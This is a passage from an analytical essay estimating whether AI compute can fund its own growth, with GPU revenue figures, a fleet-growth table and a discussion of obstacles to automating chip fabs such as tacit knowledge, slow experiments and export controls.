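Part of the feedback loop can start before robots run any factories. An AI company sells its models' work, spends the revenue on chips, and uses them to sell more work. 80,000 Hours estimates that a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run could earn $20 or more an hour if it did the job of a human knowledge worker.

The figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* can be used to estimate how much money a server earns toward buying new ones. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and networking. At 80% use, its GPUs work a total of about 56,000 hours a year, and renting them out at $2.50 an hour brings in $140,000. If running costs take 45% of that, $77,000 is left for new servers. In the table, running costs stay at $63,000 and a fifth of the servers are assumed to wear out each year.

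| Each GPU earns per hour | Left over per server per year | New servers it could buy | Size of the fleet after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $77,000 | 0.18 | 0.98 times |
| $5 | $217,000 | 0.51 | 1.3 times |
| $20 | $1.06 million | 2.5 | 3.3 times |

At ordinary rental prices, the fleet doesn't earn quite enough to replace itself. At $20 an hour, it could more than triple every year without outside investment, provided manufacturers could supply 2.5 new servers for each existing one. If they could supply only one, buyers with $1.06 million to spend per server would bid the price up towards that sum. Most of the gain would then go to chipmakers, who could use it to build fabs, and the speed of the loop would again depend on how fast fabs can be built.

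The price of AI work would also fall as the fleet grew. In this example, the fleet starts to shrink if each GPU earns less than about $2.64 an hour, though cheaper and better chips would lower that threshold. 80,000 Hours expects that, unless robots give AI more kinds of work to do, chips will eventually earn less than they cost to make, because by then everybody might already have a hundred artificial experts checking every small decision.

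It also offers some evidence that the loop already works. The leading AI companies' revenue has been growing four- to fivefold a year, faster than their computing power, which has been growing three- to fourfold. But the loop isn't paying for itself, because much of the money for those chips came from investors. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had raised about $94 billion between them by October 2025.

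*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where higher output pays for more research and advances in one field help others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of work elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. By Ord's theorem, that can't happen in a real economy with a minimum generation time. The result is more useful as a sign that the feedback loops strengthen each other and that a little automation outside software can have a large effect.

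### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The strongest objections concern the work itself, because much of what keeps a fab running is tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully explain, such as how a healthy machine sounds or which odd reading to ignore. Intel long had a policy called "Copy Exactly", under which a new fab reproduced everything in the original that might affect the chips, because engineers could not be sure which details mattered.

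One reply is that AI doesn't need a written account, because it could watch engineers through cameras and guide people's hands while it learned. In Forethought's conversation, such AI-directed human labour is the first phase of an industrial explosion, followed by machines that replicate themselves. Each new engineer also needs years to learn the craft, whereas one copy of an AI could pass on what it had learned to every other copy.

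This makes tacit knowledge look more like a delay than a permanent barrier. But the AI would have to learn from what happens in working fabs, and the companies that own them have every reason to keep their best engineers off camera. Each new generation of chip technology also requires tacit knowledge that nobody has yet, and the AI could discover it only as fast as fabs can process wafers.

A related objection is that some tasks may resist automation. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do that one. This works well if the remaining task needs little training, such as carrying boxes. Workers would need a lot of training to repair an extreme ultraviolet printer, although an AI instructor might shorten it.

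### Trial, error and distance

The need for physical trial and error is a harder objection to answer. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) separates the time it takes to produce a candidate design from the time to establish that it is acceptable and the time to make it and observe the result. AI has mostly shortened the first. Synopsys, for example, reports speedups of up to 50 times for one stage of writing and checking RTL. Wang warns that such figures don't measure total delivery time, and that generating many more candidates can even reduce the number of changes a team accepts, because sorting through them ties up engineers and test equipment.

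People who expect an intelligence explosion can fairly argue that AI should speed up chip research by learning more from each experiment, running thousands in parallel and replacing many with simulations. AI is already good at choosing what to try next. But some experiments have to happen in order, and each must wait for the previous wafers. Better simulations would reduce this waiting more than extra wafers would, but engineers can trust a simulation of a new material only after comparing it with the real material.

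The supply chain also crosses many borders. One AI chip can depend on Dutch printing machines, Taiwanese fabs and South Korean memory, so a single government can hold up the loop. From 2019 the Dutch government withheld the licence that ASML needed to sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Chinese chipmakers still made advanced chips with older machines, but the process took more steps and produced more waste.

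Binder thinks no such obstacle would hold for long, because if one country banned the robots, another would allow them, collect the profits, and could become vastly richer within a few years. He is probably right about robots, which use roughly the same parts as cars, so many countries could make them. Leading-edge chips are different, because refusing to supply one essential machine is much easier than building a replacement. A country that wanted the full-stack loop to itself would have to recreate the whole chip supply chain at home, and would have to do most of that work before the loop could start to help.
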